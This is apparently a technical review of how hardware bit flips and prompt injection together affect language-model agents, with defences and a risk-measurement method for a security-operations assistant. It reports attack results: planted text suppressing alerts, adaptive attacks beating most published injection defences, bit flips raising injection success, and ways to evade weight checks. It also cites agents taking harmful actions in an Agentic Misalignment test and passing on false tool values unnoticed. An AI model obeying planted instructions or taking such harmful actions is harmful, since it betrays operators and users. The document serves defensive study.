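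The paper also gives no rate of malformed calls for undamaged runs, so we can't tell how many the faults caused. Qwen3.8 completed more tasks with faults than without them. A random fault is unlikely to improve a model, so much of the difference probably comes from normal variation between runs. Many of the malformed calls may then have been unrelated to the faults.

### The cost of faults and the errors that look normal

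Damaged agents used more computing time because they produced more text. Across the three tests, the average output per run rose by 38.0 per cent. The increase was largest in HomeBench, where the average grew from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Accuracy there fell only from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would miss much of the effect.

In Rubey and colleagues' data, a small number of runs with runaway output accounted for 96.0 per cent of the additional tokens. Without those runs, token use would have risen by about 1.5 per cent instead of 38. These figures point to runaway output as the main cause, although Rubey and colleagues attribute the increase to agents recovering from their errors. A lower limit on output length would presumably avoid much of it.

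In AgentDojo, output rose by only 5.6 per cent, and the number of steps fell by 5.1 per cent. This number fell because the test ended runs early when agents produced runaway output.

Some faults made the agent take the wrong action even though its text stayed fluent and its tool calls stayed valid. Examples, one from each test, were a misread number, a change to a transaction that nothing in the task justified, and a report sent to the wrong recipient. Software that checks only the format of a tool call would accept all of these. The user might not notice them either, because the rest of the agent's behaviour looked normal.

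Such errors are probably most dangerous when an agent has access to money or security controls. The researchers do not report how common they are and leave that question to later work. The examples show that random damage can cause wrong actions in runs that look normal, but an operator can't estimate the risk from them.

Faults had no consistent effect on harmful choices. In Agentic Misalignment, the share of runs in which Qwen3.6 took the harmful action rose from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent. For Qwen3.8 it fell from 5.6 to 3.4 per cent, and for Granite from 5.6 to 4.5 per cent. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from the variation agents show without them.

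### Do hardware faults make prompt injection easier?

A damaged model might give less weight to its user's instructions and more to planted ones. It might also be too impaired to carry out an attacker's instructions, which would make it look safer than it is. To avoid that problem, Rubey and colleagues compared pairs of AgentDojo runs, one with a fault and one without. They used only pairs in which the agent read the planted text and completed the user's task correctly.

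On average, damaging a random weight barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 32.7 to 32.5 per cent for Qwen3.6, from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent for Qwen3.8 and from 51.3 to 49.7 per cent for Granite. The rate differed far more between models.

An average can hide a few faults with large effects, so the researchers took one random two-bit fault that had caused an injection to succeed, put it back into Qwen3.6 and reran all the AgentDojo cases. The attack success rate rose from 31.0 to 43.0 per cent overall, and from 57.0 to 92.0 per cent in the "Slack" tasks. The agent performed its ordinary tasks about as well as before, completing 58.0 per cent with the fault and 56.0 per cent without it.

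This is the clearest evidence so far that the two threats can reinforce each other. The researchers chose the fault because of one failure, then tested it on many other cases. Injections succeeded more often in those cases, which suggests a broader change in the model's behaviour. The first failure alone would prove little, since an injection may succeed in one run and fail in the next. An operator who checked the agent only on normal tasks would have found nothing wrong.

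The paper doesn't state the number of cases, so it's unclear how firm the result is. With 100 independent cases, a rise from 31 to 43 per cent would be less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. With 600, it would be more than four. The rise of 35 percentage points in the Slack group is harder to attribute to chance, because it would be nearly three standard errors even with only 20 cases. However, the researchers singled out that group for its large effect, and attacks in the same group may succeed or fail together.

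One selected fault can't show how often such faults occur. Suppose one fault in 20 raised the attack success rate by 12 points and the others had no effect. The average would then rise by 0.6 points, which is within the observed shifts of 0.2 to 1.6 points up or down. The data are therefore consistent with one fault in 20 being this dangerous, but also with far fewer.

The result also covers only one model and only damage to its weights. No experiment described here combined prompt injection with a flip in a cached system prompt, which holds the operator's rules. Such a test may be worthwhile, because Qwen3-8B broke a rule in its medical replies without anyone trying to persuade it.

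Accidental faults probably add little risk. A harmful fault would have to occur, escape ECC and remain in memory while the agent read an attacker's text. Even then, the fault would raise the number of successful attacks from 31 per 100 on the undamaged model to 43.

A deliberate attacker could search for harmful bit flips instead of waiting for a rare accident. Flip-Agent has shown in simulation that a search can find flips that steer an agent towards a chosen brand or tool, and a similar search might find flips that make it obey planted text. Rubey and colleagues found their fault in a random sample and made it in software, so they have not shown that an attacker could find a fault like it or produce it in a real GPU's memory.

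## Which defences detect or contain flipped bits and planted instructions?

Software can detect flipped bits by comparing a model's memory, or the results of its calculations, with a record made while the model was intact. In published tests, such checks caught more than 90 per cent of single flips and usually added a few per cent to the running time. They can't detect planted instructions, because the text arrives exactly as its author wrote it and there is no earlier version to compare it with. Defences against planted instructions either try to make the model ignore them or limit what the model can do if it follows them. Researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. When they could try many texts, their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

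### Checksums over weights and cached prompts

A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data so that changing even one bit almost certainly changes the number. To protect a model's weights, a server can calculate a checksum for each part of the model when it loads and again later. If the two differ, the server reloads that part from disk. This method catches a flip whether or not it affects the model's answers. But checking a model with eight billion 16-bit weights means reading 16 gigabytes, so an operator would do it at intervals, and the model could use a damaged weight until the next check.

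The KV cache changes constantly, but a full block of a shared system prompt stays the same, so a checksum can detect flipped bits in it. Yamamoto and Matsuura added this check to vLLM in a patch of about 100 lines. The patched program calculates a checksum once a block is complete and recalculates it whenever a new request reuses the block. If the results differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt.

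The patch caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. However, the test conditions were easy, because the server handled one request at a time on a workstation whose CPU and GPU share the same memory. With a separate graphics card, the server would have to copy about 2.4 megabytes to the CPU for every block it checks. The test prompt had six shared blocks, or about 14 megabytes per request. A system prompt of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, so each request would require copying about 1.5 gigabytes. Calculating the checksum on the GPU should avoid most of this copying.

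With the check, a flip normally affects at most one batch of requests. With batches of 32 requests, the flip in the earlier 20-hour example would cause about one wrong answer instead of 2,700 at the MMLU-Pro rate. Because vLLM's maintainers declined the patch, operators would have to add it themselves. A simpler option is to recompute cached prompts on a schedule. If this were done every ten minutes, at one request per second, a flip would affect at most 600 requests and cause about 23 wrong answers.

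A flip can still go undetected if it occurs after the check but before the GPU reads the block. A flip just before the first checksum is computed would be worse, because the server would record the damaged block as correct.

### Test inputs with known results

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's calculations instead of its stored bits. It runs a fixed test input through the intact model, generates one token and saves the numbers from the last layer. After each user request, it runs the same input again before releasing the answer. If the new numbers differ from the saved ones, something in the model has changed. This works because a wrong weight in an early layer affects the results of later layers.

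Researchers injected 500,000 single-bit flips into each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights. A longer test input caught more flips but took more time.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected, by model | Added running time, by model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8 to 48% | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91 to 99.8% | 1.0 to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97 to 99.9% | 3.5 to 28.9% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate above 94 per cent. At 200 tokens, the average across the ten models was above that figure, but five of the models fell below it. The added time is relative to the time taken to generate answers of up to 200 tokens, so it would be proportionally greater for a SOC assistant that replies with a one-word verdict.

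Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight, where they change its value least. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. That is reasonable for random flips, but perplexity is a weak test of harm. Yan and colleagues' attack biased a model towards Coca-Cola while raising perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

LM-Fix also detected every version of the PrisonBreak attack tested on one model, with 5 to 25 flips each. None of these attacks was designed to evade the check. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that an attacker who knows LM-Fix's fixed test input could exploit it, and that the input may not use every part of the model. A mixture-of-experts model would be especially exposed, because a short test leaves many of its weights unused.

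Tahmasivand and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Their check requires an exact match, so it could raise a false alarm if other requests in the batch change how the GPU rounds its results. To avoid this, an operator would probably have to run the test separately, although the researchers also suggest running it alongside users' requests to save time.

### Finding and repairing the damage

The simplest repair is to reload the whole model. LM-Fix is meant to avoid this by restoring only the damaged weights. It first clears the cache, in case the error is in the cache, and repeats the test. If the test still fails, it compares each layer's output with a saved copy to find the damaged layer. Wrong numbers in the output show which columns of the layer's weight table contain an error. It then turns the table by 90 degrees and repeats the test to find the rows. The damaged weights are where those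 rows and columns cross.

LM-Fix recovers the original values by solving equations that it saved in advance. For example, if a saved equation is a + 2b + 3c = 20 and the intact weights are a = 4 and b = 2, then the damaged weight c must have been 4. With more saved equations, LM-Fix can recover more weights, up to 50 per layer in the paper's design. It treats the stored bits as whole numbers, so rounding cannot introduce new errors. The extra data takes up 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's memory, or 0.3 to 0.8 gigabytes for a 16-gigabyte model.

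The researchers report that recovering this way is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model, but they don't give a recovery time in seconds. The advantage is largest for a small device that must download its model again, and smaller for a server with a local copy and a spare machine.

BitFlipScope mainly locates damage that someone already suspects. If a clean copy of the model is available, it runs the same text through both models and compares their internal results after each block, a group of layers. The first block with an unusually large difference contains the fault. The program then narrows the search to a layer, uses checksums to find the damaged table of weights and compares that table with the clean copy number by number. Karamat and colleagues located every single flip they injected into models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Copying back the clean weights restored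 full accuracy.

They estimate that their method needs about 17 million comparisons, while a full search needs 1.9 billion. This overstates the saving because they count a checksum as one comparison, although it has to read about 17 million numbers. Running the two models also requires reading all their weights.

When no clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope slightly strengthens or weakens each block's contribution and records how the model's loss on test questions changes. The damaged block stands out because strengthening it makes the answers much worse and weakening it makes them better. A model with 32 blocks needs 256 runs, and each run in the tests used 256 questions, so the method is too slow to use after every request. It found the right block in all eight single-flip tests.

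The defence can't restore the lost weights in this setting, so it switches off the damaged block. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU from 3.2 to 51.0 per cent, compared with 61.0 per cent before the damage. The larger model's accuracy rose from 3.9 to 56.0 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent before the damage. A service could use this as a stopgap, but reloading the model is better whenever an undamaged copy exists.

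BitFlipScope raised no false alarms on an undamaged model, though the researchers don't report how many times they ran that test. The flips they used almost destroyed the model. A flip that changes two facts or one opinion might barely affect the loss, so the method could miss it.

Neither repair removes the cause. An attacker who found a weak memory cell can flip it again, and a defective card may keep producing errors. LM-Fix alerts an administrator if faults recur.

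### Errors that are gone before the next check

A changed weight usually stays changed, so a later check can find it, but an arithmetic error may affect one answer and leave every weight intact. LM-Fix would detect such an error only if it recurred during the test. On some defective ByteDance GPUs, the error appeared in as few as one in 100 million repetitions, so a short test would almost never trigger it. Repeating the user's own calculation and comparing the results would catch more of these errors, but would take up to twice as much computation.

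Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that checks can safely run at longer intervals because Rowhammer is slow. They cite GPUHammer, which needed roughly 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. Later attacks have weakened this argument. GPUThor took about one minute on an A6000 without ECC. An attacker with full control of GPU memory could also change a weight, wait for an answer and restore the weight before the next check.

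Such an attacker can also do damage without changing the weights. GPUBreach ruined image models by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's arithmetic library. A checksum over the weights would have missed this change, though a test input would almost certainly have given the wrong result. But an attacker who has also taken over the host computer could alter the check itself, so software checks are most useful against accidental faults and attackers who can flip only a few bits.

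### Testing injection defences with adaptive attacks

Most papers on defences against planted text test them with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products face these attacks.

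In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, gives it to the defended model, scores how close the result came to the attacker's goal and uses the score to improve the next text. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. They allowed a large amount of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

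| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
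| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against the defences in the first row and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

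The attacker could try many texts before choosing one, so these figures are not comparable with the success rate of a single attempt. The tests also differed between defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank them.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to follow the operator's instructions first, then the user's, and to treat everything else as material to read. Another defence, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separately marked parts of the input and trains the model to obey only the instructions. An attack on StruQ placed text in the data part that imitated a message from the operator. It worked in every case tested because the model had learned to recognise the operator by how the text looked, which an attacker can copy.

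Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition. Training on a fixed set of attacks also failed there, but generating new attacks throughout training gave some real protection against attacks of the same type.

Developers' results show that training can still help a great deal. In Anthropic's coding tests without added safeguards, attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. The improvement must therefore come from the model itself, although Anthropic's figures don't isolate the effect of training.

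The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. Documents often contain instructions that the user wants the model to follow, such as the steps for installing a program. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but would fail at such tasks.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program, usually a small language model, that checks text before the main model reads it or after the main model answers. An operator can add one without changing the main model. Filters work best against familiar wording. Many of the texts that got past them in the adaptive tests looked like ordinary company rules, such as a rule that a certain step must come before the one the user requested. A filter strict enough to block these texts would also block many harmless documents, and Nasr and colleagues report that filters already had more false alarms than the other defences.

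Their attacker saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage a real attacker would often lack. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Stronger filters have appeared since, such as the safeguards that stopped every attack on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser test. These safeguards also check the agent's next action, so harmless wording alone doesn't get an attack through. But the testers had only ten attempts per scenario, far fewer than an automated search can make, so the result doesn't refute the findings of Nasr and colleagues.

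### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Some systems keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other extracts the information the program needs from emails and web pages, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks each action against fixed rules before carrying it out.

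Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. A planted sentence in the email can't add a step that deletes files, because the program already exists, but it could make the second model return the attacker's address. A rule could then stop the software from sending a confidential report to an address found in untrusted text, or require it to ask the user first.

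CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the 12 defences they tested, though several of the same researchers worked on it. The system completed 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. Tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents are the hardest to fit into the design, because the system must make its plan before it reads anything untrusted.

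Separation also doesn't ensure that the extracted information is correct. In a security operations centre, the model that reads the logs may have no tools and still report a break-in as harmless, which gives the attacker what they wanted without changing the plan.

### Limiting tools and requiring approval

An operator can also reduce the harm by giving an agent fewer powers. An agent without a file-deletion tool can't delete files, however persuasive the planted text is. Telling an agent not to act is less reliable than removing the tool, since some models in Shah's tests still issued planted commands after being told only to report.

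The software can wait for a person's approval before an agent takes actions that it needs but could misuse, such as payments. It should show the person the exact action, not the agent's description. In the Gray Swan competition's review scenario, a person who relied on the agent's description would have approved the attack.

The main drawback of requiring user approval is the time it takes. An agent that asks for approval before each step saves its user little work, and people who see many harmless requests tend to approve the next one without reading it. Approval therefore works best for a few actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

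These limits also help regardless of what caused the wrong action. An approval step gives the user the same chance to stop an agent from sending a report to the wrong recipient, whether the error came from a flipped bit or a planted instruction.

### Can injection be prevented, or only contained?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way database injection is, because language models don't separate instructions from data. It advised organisations to design systems that limit the damage. Schneier and OpenAI have taken similar positions. Most defences that relied on a model to recognise or resist planted text failed in the adaptive tests, which supports this view.

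The falling success rates in developers' tests mean that working attacks against some models have become much harder to find. Yet an automated attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded against Opus 5 in about a third of Anthropic's coding scenarios. Better training and filters deter casual attackers and give an operator more time to notice a persistent one, but they don't justify giving an agent powers that would be disastrous if a single attack succeeded.

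Containment works well when the harm is an action that software can block. But if the model only produces a summary or a verdict, there may be no such action, and the only protection is to compare the answer with other evidence.

### Failures that raise no error

Agents are poor at making that comparison themselves. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied what six models did when a tool failed partway through a task. In some trials, the tool reported a timeout, a missing function or a wrong parameter name. In others, it returned a believable but false result, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with one item missing. Each fault occurred once, and the study covered 1,920 trials on 24 tasks.

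The agents flagged a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a false value. Even the lower figure probably includes some false alarms, because the agents also flagged a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials when the tool had worked properly. Kraishan judged detection from what the agents wrote, which could miss an agent that noticed the error but didn't mention it.

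Models with reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without reasoning from the same developers, though they changed their next action more often. Adding an instruction to check every result made no clear difference. Detection of false values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent, although Kraishan tested the instruction on only two models from one family.

False values had little effect on the final state of files, bookings and other records. That state matched an earlier fault-free run in 60.4 per cent of trials with false values, compared with 63.3 per cent when both runs were fault-free. But this measure doesn't cover what the agent told the user, so it misses cases where an agent reads a false number and passes it on while leaving every record intact.

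Flipped bits and planted text can have the same effect as the faults in this study, which had other causes. A damaged weight can make an agent misread an amount, and a planted sentence can change a verdict, without any program reporting an error, so a dashboard that counts errors will miss these cases too. Kraishan recommends checking values when they enter the agent's context. Ordinary software can reject a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity or a list that has become shorter for no reason. It can also fetch an important number again from another source. These checks take work to write for each tool, and they can't catch an entirely plausible false value unless a second source contradicts it.

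### Which defence covers which threat

An operator who faces both threats needs both kinds of defence, because memory checks can't detect planted text and input filters can't detect changed weights. The table also includes ECC and restrictions on who can run programs on the GPU.

| Defence | Changed weight | Damaged cached prompt | One-off arithmetic error | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs single flips, detects most larger ones | Same as for weights | No | No |
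| No untrusted programs on the GPU | Prevents Rowhammer attacks, not accidents | Same as for weights | No | No |
| Checksum over weights | Yes, at the next check | No | No | No |
| Test input with a known result | Most single flips | Only if the test uses that prompt | Only if it recurs during the test | No |
| Checksum over cached blocks | No | Yes, except for flips before the first checksum or between a check and its use | No | No |
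| Repeating the calculation | No, both results would be wrong | No, both results would be wrong | Usually | No |
| Training on instruction sources | No | No | No | Makes success less likely |
| Input and output filters | Only if the answer is obviously broken | Only if the answer is obviously broken | Only if the answer is obviously broken | Familiar attacks; weaker against adaptive ones |
| Separating the plan from untrusted text | Fixed rules can block some wrong actions | Fixed rules can block some wrong actions | Fixed rules can block some wrong actions | Protects the plan, not the accuracy of what the model reports |
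| Fewer tools and human approval | Limits harmful actions | Limits harmful actions | Limits harmful actions | Limits harmful actions, not false reports |
| Checks on values and a second source | Some wrong values | Some wrong values | Some wrong values | Some false values and verdicts |

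## How should an operator measure these risks in a deployed system?

An operator can test how its own system responds to planted text and flipped bits, then multiply each failure rate by how often such text or flips are likely to occur. The tests can give fairly firm failure rates, but the frequency of attacks is much harder to know. In the worked example below, that frequency affects the result more than any failure rate does.

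The operator starts the assessment by listing what the system contains and deciding which attackers and faults matter. After the tests, it chooses protective measures, compares the remaining risk with a limit and keeps monitoring. It should set the limit before seeing any results, so that it isn't tempted to fit the limit to them.

### Listing what the system contains

| What to record | Why it matters |
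|---|---|
| GPU model, memory type and whether ECC is on | Researchers have flipped bits on some GDDR6 cards, and ECC makes this much harder |
| Who can run programs on the GPU, and whether the IOMMU is active | The Rowhammer attacks on GPUs all require running code on the card |
| Exact model version, number format and serving software | Failure rates can change when any of these changes |
| Whether requests share a cached prompt, and how often the server restarts | This determines how many requests one flip can affect |
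| Every field or document that an outsider can write | Planted text can enter through any of them |
| Every action the model can take without approval | This limits the harm from a wrong output |
| Alarms and rules that work without the model | They can catch an intrusion that the model misses |

An operator can easily miss items when listing the text that outsiders write. Tracing one alert from its source to the prompt usually helps find what is missing. For example, a SOC assistant might look up the registration details of a suspicious internet address, which the address's owner may have written.

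A customer who uses a model through a provider's service can't fill in most of the hardware rows and has to ask the provider. The contract should specify who reports a memory fault or a break-in, and how quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

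### Deciding which attackers and faults to test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, steal private information or get round restrictions on its use. Capabilities include "resource control", which means changing material that the model will read, and "model control", which means changing the model's parameters. Planting text in a log is resource control. Flipping bits in the weights has the same effect as model control, though NIST's examples are fine-tuning services and openly available weights.

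The operator can then describe each threat in a sentence or two. For a SOC assistant, one threat might be an outsider who wants an intrusion labelled harmless. This attacker has no account but can send any number of requests, and knows which product the SOC uses but never sees its verdicts. Another threat might be a customer on the same GPU who wants the assistant to fail. If anyone can buy the assistant, the operator should assume that the outsider has practised attacks on a copy.

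The inventory will rule out some threats. An operator that has its own GPU and runs no outside code on it can leave out Rowhammer and test only for accidental faults. It should record the reason, because moving to a cheaper shared card later would bring the threat back.

### Testing with flipped bits

The operator runs this test on a copy of the model on a separate machine, using software to change the bits. The operator first runs the model without faults to measure its ordinary variation, because otherwise there is no way to tell which wrong answers a fault caused. Rubey and colleagues ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one.

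An operator can remove the variation between runs by controlling the test so closely that two clean runs give identical answers, as Yamamoto and Matsuura did. In a busy service, the mix of requests keeps changing, so the operator has to measure the variation and subtract it instead. If 1.5 per cent of correct verdicts become wrong between two clean runs, and 4 per cent become wrong after a fault, the fault accounts for about 2.5 percentage points.

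The operator also needs to check that the injection works, because a bug that leaves the memory untouched would make the model look robust. To check this, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the top exponent bit at three places, and two of the flips turned the answers to nonsense.

Tests with random faults show what an accident is likely to do. Operators should report these results separately from those for worst-case faults, because an average can hide a few dangerous faults. In Rubey and colleagues' tests, random faults barely changed the average success rate of prompt injection, but one selected fault raised it from 31 to 43 per cent. To find such faults, an operator can take the most harmful ones from the random sample and rerun them on new tasks. The new tasks are needed because the worst of 100 results is partly due to chance.

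If one fault in 20 is dangerous, testing 59 random faults gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous fault. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the same chance requires about 3,000 tests. Random sampling therefore can't rule out a rare weakness that an attacker could find by searching. For an open-weight model on a vulnerable shared card, it is safer to assume that an attacker can make the model useless and to focus on keeping attackers off the card.

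An operator that can't inject faults can still find the answers most at risk. It marks an alert as fragile if any of 16 sampled verdicts is wrong, as Yamamoto and Matsuura did with their questions. If a fifth of a SOC's alerts are fragile, the rates from their reasoning test (7.3 per cent for fragile questions and 0.37 per cent for the rest) imply a harm rate of

0.2 × 7.3% + 0.8 × 0.37% = 1.8%

These rates may not hold for security alerts, and the rate for fragile questions was lower in programming (3.9 per cent) and trivia (2.8 per cent). But the operator would measure the share of fragile alerts in their own system. Those alerts are also good candidates for human review, even without bit flips.

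### Testing with planted text

Tests with planted text should use the assistant's real prompt, filters and tools. The operator takes recorded alerts with known correct verdicts, plants text in the fields an outsider can write to, and runs each alert with and without the planted text. The runs without it show how many attacks the assistant misses anyway. The test also needs harmless alerts, because otherwise an assistant that called everything malicious would get a perfect score.

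Pandey and Bhujang advise that the added texts include false claims of authority, imitated log structure and innocent explanations, as well as direct overrides.

A fixed list of texts shows only whether the defences stop known attacks. Next, someone who knows the defences should try to beat them within a stated budget. The operator should report how many attempts the attacker had per alert, how much time and computing power they used, and whether they could see the system prompt, the assistant's answers or a filter's scores.

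They should also give both the success rate per attempt and the share of alerts beaten at least once. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts on each of 40 alerts and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 1 per cent. If all 20 successes were on one alert, the tester beat 2.5 per cent of the alerts, but if each was on a different alert, the tester beat half of them. The repeated-attempt formula gives the same result in both cases.

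The operator has to score what the system did as well as what the model wrote. In a SOC, that includes whether the alert reached an analyst, whether the software closed it and whether any response ran. Scoring a summary requires a list of facts it must contain, such as the type of attack and the affected machine. Refusals and missing answers need their own category, and so do downgrades from "malicious" to "suspicious", which Pandey and Bhujang found in fewer than 8 per cent of cases in every triage test.

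If the threat model includes both bit flips and planted text, the operator can repeat the text test on copies of the model with the worst faults from the earlier test.

### How many trials are enough?

A test in which every attack fails doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

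(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Pandey and Bhujang's direct overrides failed on all 120 malicious entries in each triage test, but that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.5 per cent. This upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so an operator needs 300 attempts without a success to lower it to 1 per cent and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent. With one success, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

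The rule holds only for independent trials. Pandey and Bhujang got the same zero with all four defence settings, but these aren't 480 independent trials, because the four settings apparently used the same log entries. Repeating a text has a similar effect. In Shah's test on cloud logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command in 160 trials, which used 32 texts five times each. If all 160 trials were independent, the upper limit would be 1.9 per cent. If the five trials of a text always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 32 trials, and the limit would be about 9 per cent.

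For cases in between, a standard approximation is

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per text and r is the correlation between trials of the same text, from 0 to 1. With 160 trials in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, there are about 53 effective trials and the limit is nearly 6 per cent.

Repeated cases also widen the uncertainty when some trials succeed. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's programming test, four problems produced all the harm. A formula that treats all 6,780 results as independent would give a harm rate between 16 and 42 per 10,000. Yamamoto and Matsuura instead drew new random sets of questions and flips from their data many times, with repeats allowed, and recorded how much the rate varied. Their interval was 0 to 80 per 10,000.

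Comparing two versions of a system takes more trials. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates that average p, each version needs roughly 16 × p(1 − p)/d² independent trials. Detecting a rise from 31 to 43 per cent takes about 260 trials per version, and detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,900.

No number of trials covers an attack that the testers didn't think of. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

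### Mistakes that distort the results

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It looked for nine common faults in method and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the faults they contained.

The most common fault was failing to identify the model precisely, which fully affected 53 papers and partly affected nine others. To see whether this matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. The extraction success rate rose from 4.6 to 16.1 per cent between two releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tested open models compressed to fewer bits per weight, using versions from Ollama and TheBloke.

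| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that strongly compressed models appear more vulnerable, but Llama 2 from Ollama was least vulnerable at 2 bits. The 4-bit versions of CodeLlama from the two sources differ almost fourfold in vulnerability. These results follow no simple rule, so an operator has to test the exact version it runs.

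Changing the model version can also affect detection, even without an attack. When Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detection, one GPT-4 version found 82 per cent of the hateful posts and another found 41 per cent. A change that large in a SOC could do more damage than many attacks.

Another fault, found in 34 papers, was applying one model's results to other models without testing those models. An operator makes the same mistake by using a failure rate from a published study of a different model, as the worked example below has to do. Eight papers relied entirely on a language model to label data and did not check its labels. Evertz and colleagues recommend that people review a sample large enough to estimate the error rate.

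Test data can leak into a model's training. When Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test cases to the training data, a combined score for missed and false detections rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then asked seven existing models to complete 100 descriptions of code changes from a public dataset, and none completed any. They call this strong evidence against leakage, but by the 3/n rule each model might still be able to complete up to 3 per cent of such descriptions. For planted text, writing new attacks for the test is the safest precaution.

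Long inputs can also make test results misleading. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the most that some of the tested models could read. If a SOC's software cuts off long log entries, a test may seem to show that the assistant ignored planted text that it never received.

Evertz and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations, and the models they used are now old, so the effects may differ in size today.

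### A worked example

Suppose a SOC assistant reads 2,000 alerts a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day month, and 1 per cent of them are real intrusions. It labels each alert, and an analyst sees only those not labelled harmless. The assistant runs on one GPU, and the operator restarts the server every week.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Real intrusions per month | 600 | Assumed; the SOC could estimate it from past cases |
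| Share of intrusions with planted text | 5% | Assumed |
| Suppression rate (share of those labelled harmless) | 33% | Measured by Pandey and Bhujang on GPT-4o mini with fixed answers; assumed for this assistant |
| Requests between a flip and the next reload | 14,000 | Assumed; a full week, so the worst case |
| Harm rate (share of correct verdicts a flip makes wrong) | 3.8% | Measured by Yamamoto and Matsuura on reasoning questions; assumed for security alerts |
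| Undetected flips per month, by accident | 0.00038 | Measured as one corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours in ByteDance's training; assumed for this server |
| Undetected flips per month, by attack | 4.3 | Assumed; one a week |

For injection, the estimate is

600 × 0.05 × 0.33 = 9.9 missed intrusions per month

For a flip in the shared system prompt, 14,000 requests include 140 real intrusions. The estimate is then

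140 × 0.038 = 5.3 missed intrusions per flip

This assumes that the model would have labelled all 140 correctly and that every wrong label reads "harmless". Both assumptions make the figure too high.

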